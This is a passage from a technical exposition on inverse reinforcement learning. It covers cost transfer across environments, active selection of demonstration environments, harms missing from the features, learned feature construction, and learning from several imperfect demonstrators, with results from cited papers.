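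Potential shaping doesn't change predicted behaviour in the original environment, but it can cause errors when the environment changes. Suppose the true cost is 1 for the bridge and 0 for the main road. Ignoring discounting, a learned cost function might assign −4 to driving onto the bridge and 5 to leaving the east bank, where the bridge ends. The bridge still costs 1 in total, so both cost functions predict the same behaviour. If builders then connect the bridge to the north bank, drivers can avoid the east bank and its cost of 5. A planner using the learned cost function would then calculate a cost of −4 for taking the bridge, although the true cost is still 1.

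*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains that rewards described by features can be transferred between scenarios with the same features. Shared features are not sufficient, however. In the bridge example, an indicator feature for each state and action lets the cost function include a spurious bonus and charge, which it could not express if the toll paid were the only feature. A small class of cost functions can therefore identify a cost that a larger class can't, provided that the small class contains the true cost.

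Demonstrations in a second environment also help, because the cost must then explain the expert's policy in both. According to earlier results cited in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, two sufficiently different environments can identify the cost up to a constant under the entropy model. Adding a constant to the cost of every step does not change the resulting policy if all episodes have the same length. Without the entropy model, demonstrations in several environments generally identify the cost only in part.

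### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

In that paper, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues let the learner choose the environments. A laboratory can cheaply change the friction of an object or the road conditions in a simulator, whereas every demonstration takes a skilled person's time. They assume linear costs and an expert who follows the entropy model with a known β. Given a list of available environments, the method works as follows:

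1. Cycle through the environments, record m trajectories in each round, and estimate the weights by min-max inverse reinforcement learning.
2. For each environment, calculate how strongly the best policy there would respond to a change of the weights in each direction, and compare this with the information already collected.
3. Ask for demonstrations in the environment with the most left to reveal, update the weights and return to step 2.

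If transitions are deterministic, the policy planned from the learned weights after n rounds has an excess cost of at most on the order of βd²/(nm), up to logarithmic factors, in the worst environment on the list. Here d is the number of directions that the listed environments can identify. The bound requires that the first phase takes at most half of the rounds and that m is not too large. As in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the fast rate applies to a cost that includes the entropy bonus. The length of the list affects only the first phase. For a learner that keeps cycling, the same analysis gives a bound that grows with the number of environments.

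An environment outside the list adds a second term, which depends on how heavily good behaviour in that environment relies on directions that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations in the listed environments can't reduce this term.

The experiments used small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 expert trajectories, and the methods that use several environments had ten available. The table gives the largest excess cost over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

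| Method | Ten environments, evenly diverse | Ten environments, unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without the first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with both phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

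A cost function learned in a single environment transferred worse than a cloned policy, which counts against the usual argument that costs generalise better than actions. In these experiments, the advantage came from seeing the expert in several environments. Choosing them well mattered much less, except when the ten environments were unevenly diverse.

Active choice had a larger advantage in a test with 100 mazes. Without the first phase, it needed 20 trajectories to reach the level that cycling reached with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then moved at random, which showed that all the reachable squares cost the same. The version with both phases, which the theorem covers, caught up after about 60 trajectories. The results are encouraging, but the simulated experts followed the assumed model exactly and the environments were tiny.

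### A harm that the features omit

Even with unlimited demonstrations, the guarantees depend on the class containing the true cost. Suppose the true cost is w · φ(s, a) + e(s, a), where w is in the class and e is the part that the features can't express. Then

J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) = w · g + Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) e

≤ δ(π) + max |e| · Σ |ρ_π − ρ_E|

≤ δ(π) + 2 max |e| / (1 − γ).

The last line holds because each occupancy measure sums to 1/(1 − γ). The final term is the one in Syed and Schapire's theorem.

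Suppose the features are near misses and minutes lost, and a town has two routes that are equal in both. One of them passes a school, and the expert never takes it. The true cost includes 1 for every step on the school route, but neither feature records this. A learner that always takes the school route matches the expert's feature expectations exactly, so its gap is zero under every class of linear costs in these features. With γ = 0.99, its true excess cost is 100 if the whole episode is spent on that route.

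The bound allows this. Adding a constant to e doesn't change any comparison between policies, so we can set e to 1/2 on the school route and −1/2 elsewhere, which makes the last term 2 × 0.5/0.01 = 100.

More recordings would not help. They all show the expert avoiding the school, which a cloned policy could learn to do, but the learner reduces each recording to two totals. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out more generally that information about the expert can be lost when the true cost lies outside the class, and they think this partly explains why traditional apprenticeship learning can imitate badly.

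The simplex class can make the problem worse. If the school route is a minute faster, the objective counts the saved minute as an improvement on the expert and so favours that route. A low worst-case gap is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone has checked which harms the features record.

### Learned features and larger classes

An indicator for the school route would solve the problem, but someone has to think of including it. A neural-network cost such as GAIL's may not need one. If the learner drives past the school and the expert never does, the discriminator can distinguish them there and assign a high cost to driving past it. But it can also penalise harmless differences, such as a different choice of parking space. A larger class of cost functions also generally needs more demonstrations.

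Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build new features from simple ones and keep those that are relevant. They tested their method, FIRL, on a simulated highway with a "lawful" and an "outlaw" driver and many irrelevant features. The results for the lawful driver were:

| Policy | Mispredicted actions | Distance between feature expectations | Average speed |
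|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| MMPBoost, started from a speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

MMPBoost, a competing method, also constructs features but has no built-in way to discard irrelevant ones. Its imitation of the lawful driver matched that driver's average speed to three decimal places, yet videos show it sometimes speeding in the right lane, which the lawful driver does not do. Its imitation of the outlaw often sped near police cars. A linear cost can capture such rules only if it has a feature for the combination of conditions, such as high speed near a police car.

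The 2004 method did little better than random driving, which is a weakness when most of the given features are irrelevant. However, its theorem covers the mixture of policies in the training environment, not a single policy on a new stretch of road, which is where the videos show the learned policies.

### Experts who make mistakes

If the expert is imperfect, a symmetric class leads the learner to copy every fault that the features record, as the projection algorithm did with the driver who tried to hit cars. With the simplex class, the learner can improve on such faults if the features have the right signs. The learner may or may not copy faults that the features don't record, because the objective neither rewards nor penalises copying them.

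Another way to use imperfect experts is to state how imperfect they are. Huang and colleagues kept only the weights under which one expert was within ε of optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend this idea to several demonstrators, each with a declared limit εₖ. In cost form, they keep every cost c for which

J(πₖ, c) − min over π of J(π, c) ≤ εₖ for each demonstrator k.

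These conditions become linear inequalities when the value function is treated as an additional unknown, so a linear program can search the remaining costs. Each new demonstrator either shrinks the set of remaining costs or leaves it unchanged.

Demonstrations from several poor demonstrators can identify a cost that none of them optimises. Suppose a route has three junctions, and each of three drivers takes a wrong turn at a different one. A wrong turn costs 1, so each driver is exactly 1 short of optimal. Let aᵢ be the learned extra cost of the wrong turn at junction i, which is negative if the wrong turn is better, and fix the scale by requiring |a₁| + |a₂| + |a₃| = 3. If every driver must be at most 1 short of optimal under the learned cost, the only solution is a₁ = a₂ = a₃ = 1. A planner with this cost makes no wrong turns, whereas a learner that matches the drivers' average makes one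 per trip on average.

But the limits have to be accurate. With a limit of 0.9, no costs remain. With a limit of 2, the costs (−1, 1, 1) also remain, and a planner that used them would turn the wrong way at the first junction. Even correct limits may not rule out wrong costs. If each driver knew only one of the three turns, the correct limit would be 2, and the fully reversed costs (−1, −1, −1) would satisfy it.

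Kim and colleagues prove two recovery results, both of which assume that the limits don't exclude the rewards to be recovered. The first shows that the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal under every remaining reward if some weighted average of the demonstrators is close to the optimal policy and their limits are small. The second requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit is tight enough to exclude it, but it doesn't need a nearly optimal demonstrator.

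The remaining set can still contain useless rewards, such as a constant. The method therefore selects the reward in the set that maximises the difference in return between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy known to be worse, such as a language model before fine-tuning.

The experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one. The measure was how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the learned reward. With the new method, this shortfall fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With a maximum entropy baseline, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. The baseline fits the pooled behaviour, in which nearly every demonstrator ignores any given portal.

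A constant reward would get a perfect score of zero on this measure. The rule for choosing a reward guards against this, but the test doesn't directly measure how well a policy trained on the learned reward would behave.

A second experiment used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and five demonstrators, each of which could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 63.7 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 percent with all five. The maximum entropy baseline averaged 32.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected from a constant reward. This experiment also tested only how the learned model ranks answers, not what a language model would answer after training on it.

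In practice, the designer may not know the limits. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. This is a reasonable way to tune the method, but the recovery theorems no longer apply if a limit becomes so tight that it excludes the true reward.
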